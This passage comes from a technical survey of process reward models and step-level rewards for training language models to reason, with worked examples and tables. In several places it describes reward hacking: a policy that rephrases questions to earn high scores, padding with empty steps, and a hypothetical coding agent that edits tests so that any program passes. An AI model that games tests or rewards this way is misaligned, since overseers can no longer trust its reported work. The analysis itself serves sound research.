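False labels were a second problem, since the ORM had learned to give high scores to solutions that reached the right answer by wrong steps. Measuring the effect of each problem separately would have taken many more rounds of human labelling, which the researchers could not afford. They instead used the large PRM in place of human annotators to train a set of much smaller reward models, whose base models had taken about 200 times less computing power to pre-train.

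A small generator produced between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. Three series of reward models learned from the same solutions, but each series had different labels. The table shows the labels two solutions would get if the large PRM judged both correctly. One is the attempt that ended in 11, and the other is the earlier sum in which two errors cancel (42, then 81, then 100).

| Source and kind of label | Ends in 11, first mistake in line 4 | Ends in 100, first mistake in line 2 |
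|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | Wrong | Right |
| Large PRM, one label per solution | Wrong | Wrong |
| Large PRM, labels per step | +, +, +, − | +, − |

To produce these labels, the researchers counted a step as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20 per cent chance of being negative. The step labels stopped at the first wrong step, as the human labels had. The single label was "right" only if no step was counted as wrong.

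The step labels gave the best reward models at every size of training set, followed by the large PRM's single labels for whole solutions and then the final-answer check. The final-answer check did worse than the single labels because it marks solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning as correct, and the large PRM catches at least some of these. The step labels and single labels both come from the large PRM and agree about which solutions contain a mistake, so the step labels did better because they also show where the mistake is. Better-chosen solutions therefore do not fully explain the PRM's lead at large scale.

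The choice between the two outcome baselines is debatable. Lightman and colleagues prefer the one that uses the large PRM's single labels, because MATH arguably exaggerates how often wrong reasoning reaches a right answer, but they invite readers to decide for themselves. Their choice is the more cautious one, since it makes the advantage of step labels look smaller. However, this baseline doesn't remove the need for step labels, because producing it took a model trained on 800,000 of them.

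A small model can probably learn to predict a large model's step labels more easily than people's, which contain slips and differences of opinion. The experiment shows that knowing where an error occurs helps when the labels are consistent, but it may overstate the benefit when the labels come from a crowd of annotators.

The same substitution let the researchers measure how much it helped to choose convincing solutions. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each. Of the solutions they then selected for training, 80 per cent were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20 per cent were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. The large PRM supplied the labels. By comparing how fast results improved with more data, they estimated that randomly chosen solutions would have needed about 2.6 times as many labels for the same result.

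That estimate comes from a fitted line, and the largest training set fell somewhat below it, perhaps because choosing 200 of 1,000 available solutions left little room to be selective. The researchers also tried retraining the small model that selected solutions as labels came in, as they had done when collecting PRM800K. This was unstable for reasons they could not find, and it did not improve the results. There is thus good evidence for showing annotators convincing mistakes, but these experiments provide none for repeatedly retraining the model that selects them.

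### What "process supervision" meant here

No model in the paper got a reward for each correct step, though later discussions often treat the paper as a demonstration that such rewards make a model reason better. Lightman and colleagues use outcome and process supervision to mean the supervision "given to the reward model". They deliberately did not try to improve the generator with reinforcement learning, which they call a natural next step. Others have since used PRMs as rewards in reinforcement learning.

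The researchers gave the generator a little training, only to teach it to write each step on its own line. They sampled solutions to the training problems, kept those with the right final answer and fine-tuned the model on them. Still, they selected the generator's own solutions for training only by checking final answers, much like the answer filter in the DeepMind study.

In the controlled comparison, which is the paper's best evidence that step labels themselves help, the large PRM labelled the steps instead of people. The paper still calls this process supervision, so by its usage AI feedback can qualify if it labels steps. However, the large PRM had learned from the human labels in PRM800K, and the paper does not say how far removed from human labels a signal can be before the term no longer applies.

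The researchers did not automate the labelling from scratch either. They write that there was no simple way to do so, whereas checking answers was easy to automate. Methods that compute step labels from final answers appeared soon afterwards.

### OpenAI's case for safety

OpenAI's blog post announcing the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), presents them as good news for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI argues that process supervision rewards a model for following a chain of thought (reasoning written out in words) that people have approved, while outcome supervision may reward reasoning that nobody would approve, as long as the final answer is correct. It adds that reasoning produced by following an approved process should be easier for people to understand and check.

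The second part of the argument concerns the alignment tax, which is the performance a model sometimes loses when developers use safer methods. A company under pressure to release the most capable model may not want to accept that loss. OpenAI writes that process supervision has a negative alignment tax in mathematics, because it is the better method even when one counts only right answers. If that were true in other fields, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt the safer method.

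The evidence for the second part is good but limited. PRMs beat ORMs at selecting right answers, both on MATH and on the newer exams. But the comparison leaves out the cost of collecting the labels, and OpenAI says that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

The first part is an argument about training, which the experiments did not test. OpenAI writes that process supervision trains the model itself to reason in ways that people endorse, but the experiments used the PRM only to rank solutions from a fixed generator, not to reward a policy. The main results also count correct final answers and, unlike DeepMind's trace error, do not measure how often the chosen solutions contain bad reasoning. Choosing by step scores very likely reduces such errors, but a policy trained on those scores can also learn to write bad steps that score well. Such training also shapes the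 model's written reasoning directly, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that this may make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model decides. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding brevity did make the reasoning less informative.

### The four questions

| | Large PRM | Small PRMs with step labels |
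|---|---|---|
| What does the score attach to? | A written step, given the problem and the steps before it | The same |
| Who gives the score? | A model trained on human labels | A model trained on the large PRM's labels |
| Does it use what happened afterwards? | Only through the collection of the labels | Only through what the large PRM had learned |
| How far back does training carry it? | It trains no policy | It trains no policy |

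The PRM computes a step's score from the text up to the end of that step, so nothing that comes later can change the score. The labels it learns from are less independent of later text. An annotator who knows that the answer is 12 also knows that a solution ending in 11 contains a mistake, and will presumably look harder for it. Even so, annotators were asked whether each step was correct and reasonable. Line 4 is false because 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031 do not add up to 8, and it would still be false if a later mistake had brought the total back to 12. DeepMind's annotators had also been asked to judge whether the solver could still reach the right solution, which ties a label more closely to what comes next.

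The last row lists no policy because the scores were used only to rank whole solutions. A developer who wants to use the same PRM for training still has to choose γ, which the labels don't determine. That choice sets how much of the penalty for the bad addition in line 4 of the example also falls on line 3.

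## Step scores computed from final answers

Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate step labels, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced one later that year in *Math-Shepherd*. They scored each step by how often rollouts from it reached the known answer. No person or model judges the step itself, so the method needs only an answer key and computing power. It led to a large family of models called "process reward models", although all the feedback behind them comes from checking final answers.

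### Scoring a step by its rollouts

Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate it, a model that they call the completer writes N rollouts from the step, and a program checks where each one ends. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout ends correctly, otherwise 0

soft label = (rollouts that end correctly) / N

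This example uses the earlier sum of 27, 15, 38 and 20, in the version where two errors cancel. The rollout counts below are invented, with N = 8.

| Solution so far ends with | Rollouts reaching 100 | Hard label | Soft label | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem itself | 5 of 8 | – | – | – |
| 27 + 15 = 42 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.125 |
| 42 + 38 = 81 | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
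| 81 + 20 = 100 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | +0.75 |

The hard label marks the false second line as correct because two of the eight rollouts still reached 100. The completer may have rechecked the addition or made a second mistake that cancelled the first. The soft label and the change in success rate both reflect the error. But the third line, which is also false, gets the highest score in every column because it already gives the answer as 100, so every rollout from it succeeds.

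A good step can also be labelled as bad. If a problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 5 per cent of the time from a good step, there is about a 66 per cent chance (0.95^8) that all eight rollouts fail and the step gets a hard label of 0.

With more rollouts, a false step is more likely to get a hard label of 1. If the completer recovers from a false step one time in ten, the step gets a 1 with probability 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34 per cent for N = 4, 57 per cent for N = 8 and 81 per cent for N = 16. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were right 86 per cent of the time at N = 4 and became less accurate at higher N, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. They still trained their reward model on hard labels, which were more convenient, and found that the type of label made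 no substantial difference to how well the model chose solutions.

The main dataset had about 440,000 solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter completer generated eight rollouts from each step. The resulting process reward model was used to choose among 256 solutions to each of the 500 MATH test problems. With the strongest generator, it got 47.0 per cent right, compared with 45.3 per cent for an outcome reward model and 45.4 per cent for majority voting.

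Wang and colleagues also used the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues had left for later. They trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, and gave a reward at the end of each step. This improved scores by about two percentage points more than using an ORM to give one reward at the end of the solution. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B went from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent with step rewards, compared with 31.3 per cent with the single reward. On GSM8K, it went from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent.

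Choosing MATH solutions by the PRM's scores was more accurate than majority voting before PPO, but less accurate afterwards (41.1 against 42.3 per cent). Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

### Rewarding progress under a separate policy

A soft label reflects both how good the step is and how promising the solution already was. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe a search in which one step lowers a strong partial solution's chance of success by 5 percentage points, while another raises a weaker one's by 20 points. If the search keeps the partial solutions with the highest success rates, it may keep the harmful step and drop the helpful one.

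They therefore reward the change, as in the last column of the table above:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

Q^μ(s, a) is the probability of a right answer if a policy μ takes over after step a, and V^μ(s) is the same probability before the step. This is the advantage from the policy-gradient formula, except that it belongs to μ, a separate policy that Setlur and colleagues call the prover. The score for a step combines this progress with the trained policy's own chance of success after the step:

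Ψ = Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

The weight α sets how much progress counts.

The prover μ has to differ from the policy π being trained. If they are the same, A^μ is Q^π minus a number that doesn't depend on which step the policy chose, and subtracting such a number doesn't change the average update. The extra reward then pushes the policy in the same direction as the final-answer reward.

A very strong prover doesn't help either. It can solve the problem from almost anywhere, even after a line that only repeats the question, so its success rate barely changes from one step to the next. The same is true of a very weak prover, because it fails from everywhere. You can adjust a prover's strength by letting the policy make K attempts and counting a success if any of them is right, which turns a success rate of Q into 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose a useful step raises the policy's own success rate from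 5 to 10 per cent. The progress is 5 points with K = 1 and 16 points with K = 4, but only about 0.1 points with K = 128, because success was nearly certain before the step.

According to the paper's theory, a good prover gives different scores to the steps that the policy tends to propose, and those scores don't conflict too much with the policy's own advantages. Neither condition requires the prover to be better at math than the policy. In experiments with Google's Gemma models, the 27-billion-parameter policy searched better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than when it served as its own prover. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the 9-billion-parameter policy.

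The gains were larger than in Math-Shepherd. Searching step by step with progress scores was more than 8 per cent more accurate on MATH than picking among finished solutions with an ORM. Training with progress rewards made both smaller models more than 7 per cent more accurate than training with final-answer rewards alone, and was about six times as data-efficient. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration. Final-answer rewards discourage every step of a failed solution, while progress rewards still encourage the steps that helped, so the policy keeps trying them.

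They also report a case of reward hacking. When they used a strong prover's success rate as the reward, instead of the change in that rate, the policy learned to rephrase the question repeatedly and never solved it. A strong prover can still succeed after any number of rephrasings, so each one earned a high score.

### Step rewards from a model trained only on outcomes

Rollouts are expensive. A solution with ten steps and eight rollouts per step needs 80 extra completions, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, point out. Their alternative is to train an ORM of a special form and read the step scores off it. The ORM's score for a whole solution y is

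r(y) = β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π_ref is a language model that stays fixed, π_θ is a copy that training adjusts, and β is a scaling constant. Training raises r(y) for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the rest. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive parts, so the logarithm is a sum, and each step y_t has its own share of the score:

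r_t = β log [π_θ(y_t | earlier steps) / π_ref(y_t | earlier steps)]

A step gets a positive score if training on outcomes made the model more likely to write it. Suppose π_ref gives the line 42 + 38 = 80 a probability of 0.6 and π_θ gives it 0.9. With β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, the line scores 0.05 × log 1.5, or about +0.02. If the probability of 42 + 38 = 81 fell from 0.1 to 0.02, that line scores about −0.08. A model used this way is called an implicit PRM, since nobody trained it to score steps.

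Yuan and colleagues prove that these scores are related to rollouts. Add up the step scores as far as step t and call the total q_t. Then

q_t = β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

where E is the average over all the ways in which π_ref might finish the solution. The reason is that π_θ's probabilities for all the possible endings add up to 1, so the ratio averaged over endings equals the ratio for the part already written. The total q_t always lies between the average of r(y) over the endings and its maximum, which correspond to the soft and the hard label. A large β brings it close to the average and a small β close to the maximum.

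The paper takes this as a sign that implicit scores are more accurate than either kind of rollout label, which seems too strong. The equation holds for any two language models, even if r(y) can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the model's own scores for whole solutions, but not that those scores are accurate.

On the usual test of choosing among finished solutions, the best version got 50.4 per cent of the 500 MATH problems right, averaged over three generators, against 47.8 per cent for a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd with the same problems and solutions. Another version got 48.4 per cent with 38.8 times less computing for data collection and training. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the results, although Yuan and colleagues warn that noise in those labels could be the reason. Much of the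 performance was already present in the starting model, since ranking solutions by its unadjusted probabilities gave 45.8 per cent.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, 2025) turned the idea into a training method called PRIME. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how it works. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers. Training uses the results to update the implicit PRM, so it can adapt as the policy changes, unlike the fixed reward model in Math-Shepherd. Each policy update then combines the implicit rewards for a solution's tokens with the reward for its final answer, both measured against the other solutions to the same problem.

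PRIME started with a fine-tuned version of a 7-billion-parameter base model and improved its average results on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1 per cent. The resulting model also beat the developer's own instruction-tuned version of the base model on seven benchmarks, with a tenth of the training data. The 15.1 per cent gain includes whatever the final-answer rewards would have achieved alone, so it doesn't measure the contribution of the step rewards.

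Adding up imperfect step rewards also lets a policy collect many small, undeserved rewards. PURE, a method described in the same survey, uses the minimum step reward instead of the sum, so one mistakenly high score can't make up for a bad step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's reward as its return, and later steps contribute nothing.

### Rollouts, AI judges and people compared

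Most of these results measure how often models reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, also tested whether such reward models can find mistakes. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on labels from rollouts, an AI judge and people. The judge was a larger language model instructed to check each step.

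They gave each PRM two tests. In the first, it picked one of eight solutions to each problem, with problems drawn from seven collections. The second was ProcessBench, where it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and on correct solutions, so a model has to do well on both to score highly.

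| Source of step labels | Solutions | Right answers, best of 8 (%) | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| AI judge (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Rollout labels were best for picking right answers and worst for finding mistakes, and human labels were the reverse. Majority voting got 66.2 per cent right, more than any of the four. The reversed ranking explains Math-Shepherd's surprising claim that its automatic labels beat PRM800K, because Wang and colleagues had tested only how often the chosen answer was right.

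The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because the judge and the rollouts labelled the same solutions. The human labels are for different solutions, all to MATH problems, so comparisons with them also reflect the choice of solutions. Even so, the PRM trained on human labels did best on two sets of Olympiad-level problems, which its training data did not include.

Rollout labels did worst on hard problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on them had the highest ProcessBench score, 74.0, against 60.9 with judge labels and 68.2 with human labels. On the hardest set, it scored 19.8, against 36.1 with judge labels and 44.3 with human labels, partly because it flagged errors in correct solutions. In one of the Olympiad-level sets, it passed only 41.3 per cent of the correct solutions, while the judge-trained PRM passed 97.1 per cent. This would be expected if completers often fail to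 reach the right answer from correct steps.

Solutions with a right answer but a wrong step are the most direct test of whether a PRM's scores depend on more than the answer. The Qwen team's model found the mistake in 3.8 per cent of these solutions on average when trained on Math-Shepherd's data, and in 38.2 per cent when trained on human labels. Two implicit PRMs from the PRIME project found it in 23.5 and 27.4 per cent, and both scored about 31 on ProcessBench as a whole.

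Some PRMs worked, in effect, much like ORMs. Zhang and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd's released model, the two implicit PRMs and one other gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions. Rollout-trained PRMs also chose solutions better when the researchers used only the last step's score, while PRMs trained on judge or human labels did better with the product or the minimum of all the step scores.

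To fix this, the team kept only the solutions where rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the first mistake. About 40 per cent survived, and they were as useful for finding mistakes as the full set of judge labels. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained this way on a larger dataset scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 per cent in choosing answers, higher than every row in the table on both measures. Rollouts therefore contain useful information about steps, but the team needed a judge that reads the steps to separate that information from the noise.

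### When total rewards are enough

All these methods try to recover step scores from results. Jia and colleagues prove that, in principle, this costs surprisingly little. Their theorem bounds the error that remains when one judges any new policy π by the step rewards that their least-squares method has fitted to the totals:

error ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of trajectories in the data, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often π visits a state-action pair to how often the policy that collected the data visits it. Halving the error takes four times as much data, with or without step rewards.

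The theorem is surprising because C concerns single steps, whereas learning from totals might seem to need coverage of whole trajectories, since each total describes a whole trajectory. Suppose there are 20 steps with two options each, the data were collected by choosing at random, and π always takes the first option. If the state doesn't record earlier choices, each action is at most twice as frequent under π as in the data, so C = 2. But the trajectory π follows is 2^20, or about a million, times as frequent under π as in the data.

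The proof rules out canceling errors at states that many trajectories pass through. Errors cancel if, for example, a fitted reward is 5 too high at one step and 5 too low at the next, which leaves the total correct. What happens after a state does not depend on how the agent reached it, so the data contain the same kinds of beginnings with many different endings. If the error in the beginnings varied, the endings could not cancel it every time, and the totals would be noticeably wrong. The accumulated error at a frequently visited state must therefore be nearly constant. States where it isn't are rare in the data, and at most C times as common under π. The proof then goes through the trajectory layer by layer to show that the whole error stays small.

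The argument needs several assumptions:

- The true reward function is among the candidates, and the observed total is the sum of its step rewards.
- The state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.
- The data cover the states and actions of every policy that training might produce. (A more cautious version of the method needs coverage only of the best policy.)

For language models, the last assumption is the hardest to meet. If the state is all the text so far, two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole trajectories, so the bound again includes the number that the theorem was meant to avoid. In the example with 20 choices, C would be about a million again. A polynomial bound can also be large. The amount of data in this one grows with H³, which is 8,000 for 20 steps,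 although the bound is an upper limit and not the amount measured in practice.

The theorem is about how much data is needed, not how much computing it takes to fit the rewards. It also doesn't help if the totals reward the wrong thing, as when an answer check passes the cancelling sum. And it assumes that someone has already collected the data, so the learner never has to explore.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that, if some fixed distribution of data would cover all the policies under consideration, a learner that collects its own data can also learn from final rewards alone, using at most about H times as much data as a comparable method with step rewards. If the learner fits the rewards first and explores afterwards, as the earlier recipe would suggest, it can get stuck forever in uninformative regions, so it has to fit the rewards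 and the long-run values together.

They also found a family of two-step problems, with a reward that depends on d unknown numbers, where final rewards are much less efficient. A learner with step rewards needs a number of attempts that grows roughly as d², but with only final rewards, the number grows exponentially in d. The step rewards have a simple form that makes them easy to learn from, and the learner loses that advantage when it sees only their total. Final rewards are therefore nearly as good as step rewards when coverage is good, but not in general.

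### Success rates can mislead where changes do not

Jia and colleagues also asked which scores from rollouts are safe to use as step rewards. Suppose a problem can be solved by method A or method B, each in two steps. The completer always picks A and then succeeds 60 per cent of the time, which no choice of second step can improve. B always succeeds with a certain trick, but the completer never uses it.

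| | Success rate after step 1 | Success rate after step 2 | Sum of success rates | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Method B, with the trick | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.6 + 1 = +0.4 |

A policy that maximises the sum of the success rates chooses A, the worse method, while one that maximises the sum of the changes chooses B, whose lead of 0.4 equals the real difference between the methods. Jia and colleagues prove in general that using the advantages of any policy as rewards leads to the same best policy as the original reward, whereas using success rates (Q-functions) can lead to one that is worse by at least a third of the maximum reward. Soft labels are estimates of success rates, so maximising their sum is not guaranteed to produce the best policy.

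The theorem that any policy will work is consistent with Setlur and colleagues' finding that the choice of prover matters a great deal, because the theorem concerns the result of training if it finds the best policy, while the prover affects how quickly training gets there.

### Supervising the steps or spreading the outcome

In a written solution, the changes in success rate add up to the final result minus the starting success rate. For the cancelling sum, +0.125 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 0.375, which is 1 − 0.625. In this sense, progress scores do spread the outcome over the steps.

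The effect of these scores on training depends on how much each one counts towards earlier steps. With γ = 1, they count in full, and the returns at the three lines are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.75. All are positive, so training encourages both false lines, as it would with a check of the final answer. Over many runs, progress rewards that count in full towards earlier steps give the same average update as final-answer rewards, but with less noise. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only with its own progress. The second line then gets −0.5, so the scores contribute something to training that the final answer did not.

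These methods therefore provide more than outcome supervision, because rollouts show how other attempts from the same step turn out, which a single result cannot show. Some related methods do much less. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), *FreePRM* (2025) derives its provisional step labels from whether the final answer was correct.

But the outcome is still the standard for scoring each step. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on rollouts turns a PRM partly into a value model, which predicts future success. Setlur and colleagues accept this. They think process rewards should help a model find right answers, and that doing so may require trivial or even incorrect steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise argues for evaluating PRMs by their effect on policy learning.

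Computing step scores from final answers is reasonable if right answers are all one wants, but it does not ensure that people have approved the reasoning, which is what OpenAI had hoped for from process supervision. For example, a programming agent might be rewarded for passing a set of tests. Before a certain step, two of eight rollouts pass. The agent then edits the tests so that any program passes, and all eight rollouts after that step pass. The step gets a progress score of +0.75, as high as for an excellent piece of programming, although a person reading it would have rejected it.

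### The four questions

| | Math-Shepherd | Progress rewards | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the score attach to? | A written step, given the steps before it | The change that a step makes to the success rate | Each token, given the text before it |
| Who gives the score? | A model trained on the results of rollouts | A model trained on the results of a separate policy's rollouts | A model trained on checks of final answers |
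| Does it use what happened afterwards? | Yes, through the training labels | Yes, through the training labels | Yes, through the training labels |
| How far back does training carry it? | To earlier steps, unless γ is 0 | Progress stays with its own step, while the final result reaches every step | To earlier tokens |

Once trained, all three reward models score a step without access to what follows, as OpenAI's PRM did. But a rollout label also depends on the model that completes the solution. A model that was better at correcting mistakes would raise the score of 42 + 38 = 81, even though the step would still be false.

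## AI judges that grade parts of an answer

Rollout scores require a known answer to check against, and many tasks people give language models, such as writing a letter of apology, have none. For these tasks, developers collect people's preferences between responses, or avoid that cost by having another model compare the responses. The second method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, normally produces a single score for a whole response, which is less detailed than any of the step scores above.

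### One score per response

Xiao and Zhu's textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the method with a customer asking about the status of a late order. One response apologises and promises to sort things out, and the other says "stuff happens". A language model acting as judge is given the request, both responses and a short description of good service, and picks the apology. Developers can also record the probability the judge assigned to each choice, which gives a more detailed label than the choice alone. They then fit a reward model to many such choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula.

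The apology never says where the order is, but the judge's choice favours all of it, including this omission. The reward model reads the request and the complete response and gives one number at the last token, and every earlier token gets a reward of 0. With γ at 1, the return at each token equals that number, so Xiao and Zhu, in their textbook, call the training signal dense even though the reward is sparse. But the signal doesn't distinguish between tokens. They also give a reason to accept this, which is that one often can't tell how good a part of a text is before seeing the whole.

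*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this kind of feedback for its reasoning model. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of responses to questions that needed no special reasoning. It judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, because such judges can favour a response for its position. The developers averaged the verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. This left 66,000 pairs for training a reward model for helpfulness. The developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because they had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

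### Rewards for sentences and phrases

Instead of using a single score, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave rewards after each part of a response and trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. Their policies, GPT-2 and T5, are out of date, but the experiments isolate the effect of finer scores unusually well.

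In the first experiment, they trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text. The judge was Perspective, a widely used program that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. In the whole-response version, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the fine-grained version, each sentence earned the drop in toxicity that it caused:

reward for sentence j = toxicity(sentences 1 to j − 1) − toxicity(sentences 1 to j)

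Suppose the toxicity is 0 before the first sentence, 0.1 after it, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The three sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1, which add up to −0.6, while the whole-response reward is 0.4. The two totals differ by 1 for every text, so both rank finished texts in the same order. This is the safe form of added reward that Ng, Harada and Russell described, with negative toxicity as the potential. The sentence rewards add only the information that the second sentence raised the toxicity most.

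That information helped reduce toxicity. The researchers sampled four texts per prompt and averaged the toxicity score of the most toxic one across prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with whole-response rewards and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. Perspective supplied both the rewards and these measurements, so with either kind of reward, part of the improvement could come from text that Perspective scores as less toxic than it is.

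The second experiment concerned paragraph-length answers to ambiguous factual questions, based on passages supplied with each question. Three reward models looked for different faults.

| Fault | Part that gets the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 |
| False, or unsupported by the passages | Sentence | +1 or −1 |
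| Missing information | Whole response | A number fitted to comparisons |

Human annotators made the labels by marking faulty stretches of text, which took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole responses. The narrower labels were also easier to learn. The reward model for missing information predicted which of two responses was more complete 70.9 per cent of the time, while a model of overall preferences was right 57.2 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing.

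Annotators then checked answers to 200 test questions. The policy trained with fine-grained rewards made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant material than one trained on overall preferences. When asked which answer was better overall, annotators preferred the fine-grained policy in 30.5 per cent of cases and the other in 24.5 per cent, and called the rest ties. That is 61 questions against 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is therefore stronger evidence that fine-grained rewards reduced the faults they targeted than that they improved answers overall.

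The three rewards also conflicted with each other. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from about 102 to 179 tokens and its completeness score rose sharply, because the policy was copying long stretches of the passages. When they removed the factuality reward, answers became short, direct and often made up. Splitting a score into parts gives the developer more control, but the developer must also choose a weight for each part, and a wrong weight visibly changes the answers.

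People did the labelling in this experiment, so it is not AI feedback in the way DeepSeek's 66,000 pairs are. The researchers left open whether a model such as GPT-4 could replace the annotators.

### A step or a segment

Xiao and Zhu treat rewards like these as related to process supervision but distinct from it. Process-based feedback judges whether a step is correct given the steps before it, while fine-grained rewards put more weight on judging each segment independently. To see the difference, suppose a model writes a paragraph on whether 91 is a prime number, and we grade that paragraph both ways.

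| Sentence | As a step, given the sentences before it | As a segment on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 91 is odd, so 2 does not divide it. | Correct | True |
| Neither 3 nor 5 divides it. | Correct | True |
| Therefore 91 is not prime. | Incorrect, because it doesn't follow | True, because 91 = 7 × 13 |
| That makes it a composite number. | Follows from the third sentence | Unclear, because "it" could be any number |

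An AI judge that only checks facts can miss a sentence that a judge of reasoning would object to. Checking facts may be enough for a reference article, but in a proof it would pass almost any list of true statements, whether or not they follow from one another.

The fourth sentence shows why a judge can't grade a segment by reading it alone. In the textbook's formulas, the score of a segment is r(x, y, y_k), where x is the question, y the full response and y_k the segment. A step's label depends only on x and the response up to step k. The judge of an "independent" segment therefore also sees the text that comes after it. If the paragraph went on with "After all, 7 × 13 = 91", only a segment judge could use that when grading the third sentence. Wu and colleagues' reward models for relevance and factuality did read the complete response before scoring its parts.

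Xiao and Zhu also describe a variant without this access. A language model rates the text before and after a segment is added, and the difference between the two ratings is the segment's score, as in the toxicity experiment.

### When step scores become rewards

OpenAI's researchers had used their PRM only to choose among finished solutions. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) used reward-model scores to train a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with PPO. They fitted two small reward models to the human labels in PRM800K, one to score steps and one to score whole solutions. The whole-solution model predicted whether a solution contained a wrong step rather than whether its answer was right, so comparing the two models tests whether it helps to know where a mistake is.

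The best version with step scores raised accuracy on GSM8K by 33 per cent of its starting value, but versions with step scores lowered accuracy on MATH. Whole-solution scores lowered accuracy on GSM8K and raised it on MATH by about 18 per cent of its starting value. These results are weak evidence because the policy was very weak (in a side experiment, it got only 0.5 to 2.6 per cent right after training on just one of the two problem sets) and the MATH test had about 500 questions, so the relative gains on MATH may come from a handful of problems.

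Pan and colleagues merged the step scores into one reward, which the policy received at the end of the solution rather than at each step. Taking the highest step score gave the best result on GSM8K, while taking the average or the lowest made the policy worse on both tests.

Adding up step scores creates a more basic problem. Suppose that, for the earlier sum of 27, 15, 38 and 20, a PRM gives 0.9 to each correct line of working and 0.95 to a line that only restates the question, since that line contains no errors.

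| Solution | Steps marked correct | Sum | Minimum | Minimum, plus 1 for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct lines | 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Five restatements, then three correct lines | 8 | 7.45 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Five restatements and no answer | 5 | 4.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the sum, padding nearly triples the reward, and a response that never solves the problem scores higher than a short correct solution. The simplest reward in Xiao and Zhu's chapter, the number of steps marked correct, has the same defect. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that rewarding each correct step can push a model to produce too many of them, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes policies exploiting step rewards with wordy, empty steps. Xiao and Zhu also suggest adding the logarithms of the step probabilities. This ranks solutions the same way as OpenAI's product of step scores,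 so it also favours short ones.

Taking the minimum removes the benefit of padding, but the third response still scores highest in that column because it attempts nothing and so contains no bad step. Only the check of the final answer ranks it last.

### Sum and minimum compared in training

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, ran into almost exactly these problems. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum step reward instead of the sum. To achieve this without rewriting the training program, they multiply each step's reward by a weight:

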